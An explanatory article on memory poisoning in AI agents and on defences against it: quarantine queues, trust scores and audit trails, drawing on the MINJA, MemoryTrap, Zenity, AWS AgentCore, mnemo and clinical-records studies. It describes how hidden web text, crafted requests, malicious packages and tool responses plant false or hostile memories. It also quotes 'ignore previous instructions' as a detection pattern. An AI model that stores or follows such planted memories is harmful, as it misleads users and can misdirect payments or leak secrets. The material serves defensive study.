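# Quarantine and trust scoring for AI agent memory: review queues, trust distributions and audit trails

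## What agent memory is and how false or hostile content gets into it

Quarantine and trust scoring are two defences for the long-term memory of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor. Many agents now keep notes from one session to the next, and some of the content comes from outside sources such as web pages, emails, shared documents and the output of other programs. Quarantine keeps a suspect note out of use until an automated check or a person decides whether to accept it. Trust scoring gives each note a number, usually from 0 to 1, that determines how much the agent relies on it.

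Quarantine and trust scoring both defend against memory poisoning, in which somebody gets false or hostile content into an agent's memory store. The agent acts on that content later, perhaps weeks later and while helping with something unrelated.

### How an agent stores and recalls

A language model on its own carries nothing over between conversations. It works only from its context, the text that the surrounding software gives it with each request. Long-term memory is a separate database or file of items, called memory entries, that the software can copy back into the context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates entries into facts, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures, sets of steps the agent loads and follows. A bad procedure can do the most direct damage because it governs what the agent does, while a bad fact only informs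 its reasoning.

Suppose an employee tells her AI assistant in March that her company books all travel through its own portal. The software saves this as one dated line. When the session ends, the conversation is no longer in the context. In May her flight is cancelled and she asks what to do. The software compares her question with the stored entries and places the few closest ones in the context with it. The model reads the line from March and directs her to the portal, although she hasn't mentioned it again. The steps from her remark to the saved line are called the write path. Selecting the entry and putting it back in the context is called retrieval.

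Most software uses embedding similarity to choose which memory entries to retrieve. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is close to 1 for texts on the same subject and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine does not depend on whether an entry is true or who wrote it.

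Some agents, such as HERMES from Nous Research, load memory without searching it. At the start of every session, HERMES puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types. The OpenClaw agent searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

### Four write channels

In the example, the model saved the employee's remark because of a standing rule in the assistant's instructions, although she never asked for a note. Dash and colleagues call such a route into memory a write channel, and they identify four.

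| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A direct order to remember something | The order itself |
| System-prompt policy | Incoming content that seems to fit a standing rule, such as one to save relevant information | The model's judgment under the rule |
| Compaction | The context fills up or the session ends, and the model condenses the history | The summarising prompt and the model |
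| Experience to procedure | A finished task that looks reusable, for instance a new workflow or a recovery from an error | The model's own judgment |

The first channel stores what somebody dictated, but in the other three the model chooses what to store, often under loosely worded instructions. Dash and colleagues find that agents typically save these choices without any check. The model receives the user's words, a fetched web page and old memories as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which part came from whom, so it may follow an instruction to remember something even when the instruction comes from a web page. A summary made at compaction can also mix a stranger's claim with the user's own statements. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls this blending of untrusted with trusted data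 "trust laundering".

### How poisoning differs from prompt injection

Memory poisoning resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of the user's wishes. An injected command works only while it is in the context, which is usually no longer than the session. A poisoned memory entry can affect later sessions after being stored only once.

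*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's post for the security company Forcepoint, describes an assistant that visits a web page of travel advice. Hidden text on the page names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The browser tool converts the page to plain text, including the hidden parts, and the assistant stores the claim. A month later the user's flight falls through, and the assistant recommends the fake provider. Faizan demonstrates this with a short Python script that uses fixed text patterns where a real assistant would use a language model, and the page it reads contains the exact phrases those patterns match. The script illustrates the mechanism, but it can't be used to estimate how often a real assistant would store such a claim.

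The delay also lets attacks get past tests that examine one step at a time. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated attack runs on agents with memory. The colleague writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* that some of the attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction and became apparent only later.

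Unlike an injected command, a poisoned memory entry need not tell the agent to do anything. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that says re-entering login details at a certain outside address is standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. This is phrased as a fact and looks useful, so an agent told to save useful facts may well save it.

A filter's recall is the share of hostile items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, all built against prompt injection, on poisoning attempts and harmless text. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its guard, did best, with a recall of about 68% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its recall was 84% on attacks with visible markers, such as an order to remember, and 42.5% on attacks without them. DataFilter flagged 23% of the hostile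 items and 53% of the harmless ones, which is worse than using no filter. Retraining on poisoning examples helped little. It raised the recall of one filter, PIGuard, from 38% to 48%, but also raised its false positive rate from 0.3% to 5%.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the check belongs on the write path. There, the software can evaluate whether an outside document should be allowed to set network policy, which it can't determine from the document's wording.

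### MINJA and the rates that describe an attack

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, the attack that designers of memory defences most often test against. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker could edit the memory store directly, but the MINJA attacker is just another user of the same agent, who types requests and reads the answers. The requests lead the agent to produce faulty reasoning, such as that one patient's data are now stored under another patient's number, and the software saves the exchange as a worked example for later use. When someone then asks about the first patient, the software retrieves these examples because they resemble the question, and the agent follows them and retrieves the wrong record.

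Two further rates measure such an attack. The injection success rate is the share of attempts that get the hostile record into the store. The attack success rate is the share of later test requests on which the agent answers or acts as the attacker wants. Dong and colleagues reported average rates of 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success across three kinds of agent, handling hospital records, online shopping and exam questions. Attack success ranged from 57% on one hospital dataset to almost 99% on the shopping site.

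These figures come from agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since replaced. The set-up also favoured the attacker, since all users shared one memory and it began empty or with four harmless records. Dong and colleagues reply that even if each user has a separate memory, an attacker could hijack an account, which is true but is a different and harder attack. Raising the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100 cut attack success from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset, but success stayed above 80% on the other hospital dataset and the shopping site.

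Dong and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model that classifies content, and asked it to flag any request that might carry a risk. On the first hospital dataset, it flagged 123 of 135 attack requests (91% recall) and 34 of 50 harmless ones (a 68% false positive rate). On the shopping agent, the same prompt flagged 53 of 135 attack requests (39%) and none of the 50 harmless ones. Judging a defence therefore requires knowing its false positive rate and the kind of content it was tested on, as well as its recall.

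Dash and colleagues' "attack success rate" counts only successful writes, which are injections in the sense above. They report separately how often a written entry changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that worked from end to end. HERMES stored 64.5% of plausible false facts, and 42% of those took effect later, so about 27% of attempts succeeded. OpenClaw stored 8.3%, and 5.9% of those took effect, so about 0.5% of attempts succeeded.

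Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the design of the memory. HERMES writes to memory under a looser rule and loads what it has written into every session. Both features also help an agent on long tasks, so nobody can simply switch them off. Dash and colleagues tested only this model, so it is unknown how far the percentages carry over to others.

### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

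The clearest case in a commercial product is MemoryTrap, a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cisco researchers started with a common routine in which a developer asks the agent to set up a code repository and approves its offer to install the packages the code needs. A script inside a package then overwrote the agent's memory files for every project. At the time, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, where they carried high authority. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and the agent obeyed each time. When Cisco planted a hostile memory, the agent advised the user to keep a secret access key in the shared source code and gave no warning.

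Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software security body OWASP, Habler calls this the right fix for the path that Cisco had found. The change gives a poisoned entry less authority but doesn't change how entries are written. Anthropic told Cisco that scripts running as the user are allowed to change memories by design, and that users must vet the packages they install. That position has some merit, since an attacker who can run code on a developer's machine has other ways of doing harm, but memory also let the attack persist across projects and after a restart.

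Criminal use of memory poisoning seems to be rare so far. According to David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the firm Conscia, attackers do not yet use it broadly, and most demonstrations come from researchers (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, November 2026). *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public add-ons for OpenClaw, also suggests that it is rare. The audit judged 49 add-ons likely to be malicious and describes one of them as poisoning the agent's memory. Its other examples steal card details, passwords or wallet keys, or manipulate votes.

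Some companies have tried to make AI assistants remember them favourably. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, in links that passed through email. The prompts were hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. All the companies were real businesses, in fields that included health and finance, and free software for making such buttons was available.

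Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many assistants stored the instruction or later acted on it. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Still, the report qualifies Kasabji's view. He may well be right if "attackers" means criminals, but if it means anyone who tries to write to another person's assistant without asking, dozens of firms were already doing so by early 2026. Such entries are also harder for defences to judge, because the claim that a certain health site is a good source may be neither false nor hostile. The problem is that the site made the claim about itself and the user never agreed to it.

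### What a defence can do with a suspect entry

Judging an entry by its origin requires provenance, a record of the entry's source, channel and time. A defence can use provenance to assign a trust label, a category such as internal or untrusted, or to calculate a trust score for the individual entry. It can then handle the entry in four ways, which overlap with those Faizan proposes for risky memories.

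It can reject the entry outright. This takes little effort but is final, so if the judgment was wrong, the agent loses useful information and the user may never find out.

A memory system can store a suspect entry with a low trust score so that better-supported entries outrank it. This keeps the information, but it protects the user only if retrieval uses the score and a better entry exists. If the poisoned entry is the only one on a subject, it may still rank first.

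A defence can also exclude the entry at retrieval, by checking it again just before the software places it in the context. By then more may be known, for example that the source has been planting the same claim elsewhere. This requires a check on every retrieval, and in an agent like HERMES, which loads its memory at the start of each session, the check has to run before loading.

The system can also quarantine a flagged entry and leave the decision to a further check or to a person. A false alarm then takes some of a reviewer's time, and the agent works without the entry until someone has looked at it.

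## How a quarantine queue works: the AWS design for agent memory

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published instructions for quarantining suspect content before it enters AgentCore Memory, the memory store in its service for running agents. AWS supplies the store and the filters, but *Encrypt your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory* makes the customer responsible for preventing memory poisoning, so each customer has to build its own queue.

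Suppose a small company has an agent that reads its mail and prepares its payments. A memory entry from January lists the company's paper supplier's account as ending in 4417. In June, someone emails in the supplier's name to say it has changed banks, and gives an account ending in 9082. Fraudsters often send such emails, but suppliers also change banks, and the wording of the email isn't enough to tell which has happened.

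*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a single crafted email to plant a dormant instruction in an agent's memory. The instruction takes effect only when the user later brings up a sensitive topic.

### Validation and the queue

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* sets out three checks for the customer's software to run before it stores anything. A syntactic check compares the input with a schema, which lists the required fields, their types and their maximum lengths. A semantic check sends the text to Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filter for prompt injection, forbidden topics and sensitive information. A contextual check tests whether the content fits the agent's current task. AWS warns that keyword filters miss commands written in base64 (an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits) or with look-alike characters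 from other alphabets, both of which a language model can still read.

The software stores items that pass, blocks and logs those that are clearly harmful, and sends ambiguous ones to a queue in Amazon SQS, a message-queue service, for a person to review. Each queued item includes the agent's ID, the session's ID, a timestamp and the source. AWS doesn't ask for it to include the reason it was held or any stored entry it contradicts, but the reviewer of the supplier's email would need both.

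While a memory is under review, the agent carries on with other work, and other memories go into the store as usual. This works for a note about somebody's favourite airline. But a payment agent still has invoices to pay during the review, so someone has to decide which account it should use in the meantime.

The software also counts passes, blocks and quarantines, and raises an alarm when the rejection rate climbs. The alarm can reveal a campaign of many attempts, but one forged email won't raise the rate enough to trigger it. AWS advises reviewing the queue regularly to find new attack patterns and adjust the filters.

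The supplier's email might never reach the queue. It is correctly formatted, it contains no command to the model, and its subject, a supplier's account, fits a payment agent's task. AWS's contextual check compares the input with the task, not with the entries already in memory. The customer would have to add a rule, for example that every change of payment details counts as ambiguous. AWS's design allows such a rule because it doesn't define the limits of "ambiguous".

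### Why the check comes before extraction

AgentCore Memory stores content in two stages. The customer's software first calls the CreateEvent operation, which saves a message or other event in short-term memory. A background process then extracts facts, preferences or summaries from the events and consolidates them with existing long-term entries, according to AWS's *How it works*. This process runs automatically once the customer has chosen what kinds of memory to extract.

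If a check ran after CreateEvent, the extraction could finish before the check did, without anyone noticing. The software also couldn't edit the text after CreateEvent, because events are immutable.

Extraction also removes evidence that a filter could use. The default prompt for factual memories asks the model for a simple sentence that makes sense on its own, so an urgent-sounding email from an odd address could become "The paper supplier's account ends in 9082".

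AWS recommends running Guardrails a second time, just before consolidation. With AgentCore's built-in strategies, AWS runs extraction and consolidation, so a customer who wants the second check will probably need a self-managed strategy, in which the customer runs the whole pipeline.

AWS's *CreateEvent* documents a milder way to hold content. The software can mark an event with the value SKIP, which keeps it in short-term memory but out of long-term extraction. During the session, the agent can still discuss the supplier's email and could still pay the wrong account, but it won't carry the email into the next session as a long-term memory. To release the content later, the software would have to write it again as a new event, because the original can't change.

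### Writes that bypass the check

Many applications check only the requests that users send from outside. AWS names three other write paths that this check does not cover: tool output, messages between agents, and consolidation.

The user makes a harmless request to deal with the day's mail, and the mail tool returns the text of the supplier's email as tool output. If the mail agent then passes the new account number to a separate payment agent, the payment agent receives it from another agent instead of an outside sender. Consolidation may later produce a line recording that the supplier has moved from the old account to the new one. Checks on incoming requests never examine that line because nobody sent it.

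AgentCore's defaults limit how tool output can reach memory. For facts and preferences, extraction uses only user and assistant messages, and the default prompts tell the model to take information only from the user's words. However, if the agent replies that it has noted the new account, that reply is an assistant message, and the claim stays out of memory only if the model follows the prompt. AWS also advises customers to include tool results when they use episodic memory, which records how past tasks went.

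Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes an attack that used this route against an AgentCore agent. A response from a hostile tool server planted an instruction in the agent's long-term memory to encrypt the data it wrote to the company's customer database, so every later interaction with the agent did damage.

In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that Guardrails can also check the outputs of an agent's actions and the inputs to its calls to tools and other agents. This should catch more injected commands, but not a plausible false account number, which contains no command. Full coverage also seems uncommon, or at least advanced, since AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* places a shared check on all write paths at the fourth of five maturity levels.

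### The states of a held entry

AWS recommends human review but does not specify who may release an entry, how long it may wait or what happens to related memories. A working queue needs rules for all three. An entry needs only four states: pending, released, rejected and expired. It stays pending until someone releases or rejects it, and expires if nobody does so in time.

While the entry is pending, the company has to choose how much of it the agent may see. If the agent sees nothing, it will pay the next invoice into the old account without mentioning that anyone has questioned it. If it sees the whole entry with a warning attached, it may ignore the warning. A compromise is to tell the agent that the supplier's bank details are under review, withhold the new number, and have the payment software block transfers to that supplier. The block matters because the agent can still reread the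 email with its mail tool.

The person who releases an entry must be able to find out whether it is true. A security analyst can recognise an injected command but doesn't know where the supplier banks. The company's bookkeeper can phone the supplier to check, using a number from an old invoice. A second email shouldn't count as confirmation, because the same person may have sent both. The agent shouldn't be able to release the entry itself, because text in an email could persuade it to. The company could enforce this by following AWS's advice to restrict which roles may call CreateEvent, and allowing only a reviewer's role to write released entries.

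The reviewer also has to deal with the January entry. AWS's default prompt for consolidating facts instructs the model to add a contradicting fact as a new entry. Releasing the quarantined entry could therefore leave the agent with two accounts for the same supplier, and it might use either.

After a reviewer rejects an entry, the software should keep a record of it that the agent can't access, so that the reviewer can recognise the same account number if it turns up a month later from another address. The rejection is also a reason to recheck anything else the sender has added to memory.

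An entry expires if nobody decides on it before a deadline. Releasing it automatically would let an attacker succeed by waiting, or by flooding the queue so that reviewers fall behind. Deleting it automatically could lose a genuine change. SQS deletes messages when their retention period ends, so deletion is the default. Losing a note about an airline does little harm, but for bank details it would be safer to keep the old entry in force, leave the payment stop in place and pass the case to another reviewer.

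Memories derived from the held entry need a decision too. AgentCore can summarise each session, and if the agent told the user about the email, the summary may contain the new account number even though the email is in the queue. The software should hold that summary with the email and, after a rejection, delete it or rewrite it without the claim. AWS describes something similar at its fourth level of maturity, a "circuit breaker" that quarantines affected entries across other agents when a model hallucinates. Finding those entries requires lineage, the links from each entry to the entries and sources it came from.

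### Overwriting, holding or asking

A contradiction check compares a new entry with stored entries on the same subject. When it finds a conflict, the system can replace the old entry, hold the new one or ask the user.

| Response | If the supplier has changed banks | If the email is forged |
|---|---|---|
| Silently overwrite the old entry | The agent pays the right account at once, with no work for anyone | The agent pays the thief, and nobody gets a chance to object |
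| Hold the new entry | Payments wait or go to the old account, so the supplier may get its money late | The old entry stays in force and the company loses nothing |
| Ask the user | The agent pays the right account once the user confirms | The result depends on whether the user checks by some means other than the email |

Overwriting has advantages when new information is usually true. When a user moves house, for example, the new address should replace the old one. Mem0, a company that makes memory software for agents, promotes its product as replacing outdated information instead of accumulating it, and claims that this cuts the text sent to the model by up to 80%.

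The damage from a bad overwrite is partly reversible. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, consolidation in AgentCore marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them. An investigator could recover the old account number, though by then the company may have sent the money.

Asking the user works only if the user knows more than the agent does. If the bookkeeper reads the same forged email and clicks "yes", the false entry becomes confirmed and looks more reliable than before. The question should show both accounts, the source and date of each, and advice to call the supplier on a known number.

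Some software lets the developer choose how to resolve conflicting entries. *Graph Conflict Detection & Resolution (RML-1217)*, the documentation for part of an open-source memory library, lists four strategies: keep the newer entry, keep the one with higher confidence, merge them, or leave the decision to a person. Keeping the newer entry favours the forger. Keeping the one with higher confidence helps only if the confidence scores are accurate, and merging two account numbers makes no sense.

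Contradiction checks also protect whichever entry arrived first. If the forged email had arrived before the agent's memory held any account for this supplier, it would have contradicted nothing, and the check would have flagged the genuine details later. An attacker can also try to avoid a conflict by adding an exception, such as a separate account for urgent invoices.

### Forcepoint's risk score

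The proposal by Faizan at Forcepoint combines a contradiction check with a risk score. It stores each memory with its source, its date, whether the user has confirmed it, and two numbers for risk and trust. In his example these are 70 and 30. A risk engine between extraction and long-term storage adds up points:

- 30 points for wording meant to shape later behaviour, such as "from now on".
- 30 points for a domain, contact or vendor that the organisation hasn't met before.
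- 40 points for a contradiction with a stored memory.
- 20 points for a change in a sensitive category, such as banking details, whatever the source.

Faizan also considers the source's reputation, rating a company wiki as low risk and an unknown web page as high risk, but he assigns no points to it. He doesn't say what point total should lead to rejection, quarantine or a question to the user.

The supplier's email scores 60, from the contradiction (40) and the banking details (20). A genuine notice with the same content would also score 60. If the real supplier adds "from now on, please use our new account", the genuine notice scores 90, while a forged one without the phrase still scores 60. The total shows that an entry deserves attention, but not whether it is true. A separate rule in Faizan's proposal provides the protection by holding any contradicting memory until the user confirms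 it.

Unlike the proposal, the accompanying Python script scores stored memories when the agent retrieves them, and it has no contradiction check. A memory gets 25 points for each of five tests it matches, and the agent refuses to use it if the score reaches 50. One test is whether the memory lacks the user's confirmation. The script marks every new memory as unconfirmed and provides no way to confirm it, so the agent refuses any memory that matches one other test. A harmless note that somebody "prefers booking aisle seats" would reach 50 because it contains the word "booking".

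Faizan describes the script as a proof of concept and reports no detection rates for either version. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* argues that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how the agent treats a false memory that gets through. That seems right, and it applies equally to AWS's queue.

### The quarantine code in mnemo

Mnemo, an open-source memory database for agents, has working quarantine code. It adds up points for each new entry and quarantines those that score 0.5 or more. A phrase typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", adds 0.5. A phrase such as "remember this" adds 0.6 if the entry came from a web page, document or email. An unusual length and an unusual importance rating add 0.3 each, and a sudden burst of writes adds 0.4, so none of these three is enough for quarantine on its own.

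The library also has an optional outlier check, which compares the embedding of a new entry with a baseline trained on the agent's usual entries. It expresses the distance as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average. The threshold suggested in the code's comments is 3. An entry beyond the threshold gets 0.5 points, enough for quarantine on its own. Mnemo introduced this check because lists of phrases miss hostile text that an attacker has reworded. The check is off by default and does nothing until the operator has trained a baseline.

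A polite notice about new bank details would probably score zero because it contains none of the listed phrases and its length is ordinary. The outlier check is unlikely to flag it, since account details are normal content for a payment agent. Mnemo has a function that detects conflicts between stored entries, but the quarantine score doesn't use it.

Mnemo's code has some of the gaps that AWS warns about. It treats tool output as a trusted source and exempts it, along with user input and model responses, from the "remember this" check unless the calling software has tagged the text as coming from the web, an email or a similar outside source. The code's comments describe the check as a defence against attacks like MINJA, but MINJA text arrives as user input, so the check could skip it if it is correctly labelled as user input.

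Mnemo 0.4.4 reverses AWS's order. It stores and indexes an entry before checking it and setting the quarantine flag, so a suspect entry is briefly in the store without a flag. If the operator has configured a cache, Mnemo also puts an unflagged copy there. Whether the agent sees that copy depends on how retrieval uses the cache. If encryption is on, Mnemo encrypts the text before the check, so the phrase lists can't match anything.

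Mnemo offers more help than AWS's guidance in deciding what a reviewer should see. Its `replay_quarantine` function lists the held entries in date order, with their content, source and reasons for the hold. It searches at most 10,000 of the agent's entries, so it can miss quarantined entries in a larger store.

Mnemo lacks most of the later stages of review. It records quarantine as a yes-or-no flag with a reason, so it can't distinguish a pending entry from a rejected one. In version 0.4.5 the engine has no function for releasing a held entry, so a developer would have to write one. A cleanup function deletes expired entries and logs each deletion, but the expiry date sets an entry's general lifetime, not a deadline for review. A held entry without an expiry date can stay in quarantine indefinitely.

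### OWASP's guidance and the published tests

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks, includes memory and context poisoning as ASI06. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, gives the main defences as checks on writes, separate memories for separate users, scores based on provenance, gradual decay of unverified entries, and human review of high-risk recalls. Decay would deal with queued entries that nobody verifies. With review at recall, the bookkeeper would check the new account before the agent used it, even if the email had passed every earlier check.

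OWASP also has a reference implementation, Agent Memory Guard, which screens every read and write between the agent and its memory, according to *Stop AI agents from being weaponized through their own memory (OWASP)*. The operator writes a policy that allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks each kind of finding, and can restore the memory from an earlier snapshot.

Of the designs compared here, only Agent Memory Guard has published detection rates. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory* reports a recall of 92.5%, no false positives and a median delay of 59 microseconds. These results are good but depend heavily on the test cases. The guard's detectors check for signs like injection markers, leaked secrets, tampering and unusual size, and the supplier's email has none of these. The best filter that Dash and colleagues tested lost half its recall on attacks without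 visible markers.

AWS and Faizan give no test results for their designs. Mnemo reports that its software detected every single-byte change to stored records in a test. That is useful evidence that the software can detect tampering, but the test does not measure protection against poisoning through the normal write path. The forged email would pass the check because nobody altered the record after the agent stored it.

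## What a distribution of trust scores shows: the clinical-records experiments

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests a trust-scoring defence against attacks that poison memory through the normal write path, and reports the defence's scores as well as its decisions. The scores of many entries form a trust distribution, usually drawn as a histogram. In one run, the defence gave 54 poisoned entries a perfect score.

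### A memory shared by a whole hospital

The agent in these experiments answers hospital staff's questions about patients. It writes a short program that looks up the answer in a database of health records. It then stores the question, the background knowledge it used and the program as a worked example. The agent uses one memory for all staff, so an example from a doctor's question can help it answer a similar question from a nurse.

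The attack is a version of MINJA, with requests claiming that the data of patient 027-22704 now live under the number 015-91239.

When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues then put six correct entries in the memory, two of them about the same patient. The success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

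They attribute the fall on GPT-4o-mini to how the software retrieved entries. For each new question, it picked the three stored entries with the smallest Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A clean question about a patient is closer to another clean question about that patient than to one that also contains a second patient's number, so the correct entries took the places that the poisoned ones would have had.

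The protection weakened when the software retrieved more entries. With ten entries retrieved and four attack prompts instead of two, attack success rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. Six correct entries and four poisoned ones make ten, so the software probably placed the entire memory in the context.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital, where the memory could hold millions of records. That is plausible for a patient whom staff ask about often. But by their own explanation, the useful entries are those about the same patient, so a newly admitted patient would have little protection however large the memory was. The 6.67% figure is also rough. It fits one success in 15 trials or two in 30, but it can't come from 50 trials, where each success would count for two percentage points.

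### From failed checks to a number

The defence starts with a guard, which runs on the same language model as the agent. Before the agent acts, the guard searches the request for suspicious control characters and phrases such as "Knowledge:" and "ignore previous". It can also use the language model to check doubtful requests. If the risk seems high, the agent skips the request.

Otherwise the agent answers, and the guard inspects the program it wrote. The guard looks for dangerous operations, such as opening files or network connections, and may ask the model whether the program is relevant to the question. Each failed check takes a fixed penalty off the trust score. In simplified form,

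trust score = 1 − (sum of the penalties for failed checks).

A second layer of software then adjusts the score before anything enters the memory. It compares the agent's answer with the correct answer in the dataset, can rerun the program in a sandbox (an environment cut off from other systems), and searches for phrases typical of the attack, such as "use patient Y instead". It stores the entry only if the score is high enough and no critical check has failed, and it logs each decision.

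The software uses the score again at retrieval. It lowers the score according to the entry's age, excludes entries that fall below a threshold, and ranks the rest by a combination of trust and similarity to the question. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues do not state how large the penalties are or how fast the score decays.

Suppose an entry loses 1% of its remaining trust each day. An entry that starts at 1.0 falls below 0.5 after 69 days, and one that starts at 0.6 does so after about 19. Decay is meant to reflect that old information is more likely to be out of date. But correct entries lose trust at the same rate as poisoned ones, and correct entries protected GPT-4o-mini. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can also write to memory just before the victim asks. The poisoned entry would then be newer than the correct ones, so decay could help the attacker.

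### The two runs

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues ran the defence once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a set of 101 poison queries.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate entries | 23 | 151 |
| Score below 0.5 | 23 | 69 |
| Score from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.8 | 0 | 82, all at 1.0 |
| Mean score | about 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Accepted | 0 | 82 |
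| Poisoned entries among those accepted | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory stayed empty, so it couldn't be poisoned but was also of no use to the hospital. Only two of the 101 poison queries reached a decision by the memory layer, and Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues think the guard probably stopped many of the others earlier. If those two queries account for two of the 23 candidates, the other 21 were presumably harmless, and the defence rejected them too.

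With Gemini, the defence accepted 82 entries, and about two-thirds of them (54) were poisoned. The other 28 were harmless questions about the targeted patients. The 69 rejected entries scored between 0.28 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.35.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues attribute the failure to overconfidence, since the model accepted the attackers' justifications, but this explanation is incomplete. All 54 poisoned entries contained "Knowledge:", which is on the guard's list of suspicious phrases, so the input check should have caught them before any scoring. It is also unclear how they passed the comparison with the dataset's answers. Perhaps the agent did not follow the redirection and answered correctly about the original patient. The stored entry would then have contained a correct answer next to a hostile instruction, and a check on the answer alone would have passed it.

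The comparison with known answers gave the defence an advantage that a working agent wouldn't have, because a hospital that already had the correct answers wouldn't need to ask the agent.

### Reading the histograms

The GPT-4o-mini scores form a single group between 0 and 0.4, probably because the gate was too strict. The same histogram would appear if every candidate were hostile, in which case rejecting them all would be right. Telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge of the entries.

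The Gemini histogram has clusters near 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean, 0.70, falls in the wide, empty gap between the upper two clusters. Someone who saw only the mean might conclude that the memory was moderately trustworthy throughout, but the defence was in effect classing each entry as either trusted or untrusted.

The reported numbers imply that any threshold above 0.40 and up to 1.0 would have produced the same decisions in the Gemini run. Calibrating the threshold carefully, as Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues advise, would therefore not have kept out any poisoned entries unless the threshold was set to reject every entry. The paper does not draw these conclusions.

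If a quarantine queue like the one AWS recommends had held entries scoring from 0.5 to 0.8 as ambiguous, it would have received nothing in either run, while 54 poisoned entries went straight into memory. Reviewers could easily have taken the empty queue as a sign that no poisoned entries were getting through.

Part of the clustering may come from how the score is calculated. A few fixed penalties can add up to only a few different totals, so gaps are likely whatever the entries contain. Clusters also appear when a language model, even a newer one, chooses the number itself. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six newer models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. A scale from 0 to 20 produced somewhat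 more informative ratings for every model.

A cluster of trust scores can also reflect the score that agents start with. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that scores the agents that write to it instead of the individual entries. Every agent starts at 1.0 and loses up to 0.03 each time the system flags its content, with smaller deductions as its history grows. The system blocks writes from agents that score below 0.3. By the published formula, an agent with no recorded good behaviour would reach that point only after 27 flagged items. A cluster at 1.0 may therefore show only that most agents are new.

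Histograms are probably most useful for comparing one period with another. A shift in the scores may come from a change in the scorer if it follows a software update, or from a change in the incoming content if there was no update. In the two clinical runs, which used the same defence and attack set, replacing the model raised the mean score from 0.28 to 0.70. An operator who replaces the model therefore can't assume that the old threshold still works.

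### Whether the scores were right

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues looked for low-scoring entries that the defence had accepted and high-scoring ones that it had rejected. They found none and concluded that scores and decisions "aligned cleanly". But the defence used the scores to make its decisions, so there could hardly have been a mismatch. They found the failure only when they read the accepted entries.

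The paper does not report which of the 69 rejected entries were poisoned, so we can't calculate the exact false quarantine rate. We can estimate a minimum if we assume that each of the 101 poison queries produced at most one candidate entry. Since the defence accepted 54 poisoned entries, at most 47 of the rejected entries were poisoned and at least 22 were harmless. The defence would then have rejected at least 22 of 50 harmless entries, a false quarantine rate of 44% or more.

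Under the same assumption, harmless entries made up 34% of those the defence accepted and at least 32% of those it rejected. Even in the best case, the accepted entries were hardly safer than the rejected ones, and accepting entries at random would have worked about as well. The histogram doesn't show this, because the two groups look perfectly separated in it.

Calibration is the property that was missing. A trust score is calibrated if it matches the share of entries that turn out to be sound, so that about 80% of the entries with a score of 0.8 are sound. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts entries into bins by score and averages the gaps:

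ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share of sound entries in bin b − mean score in bin b|

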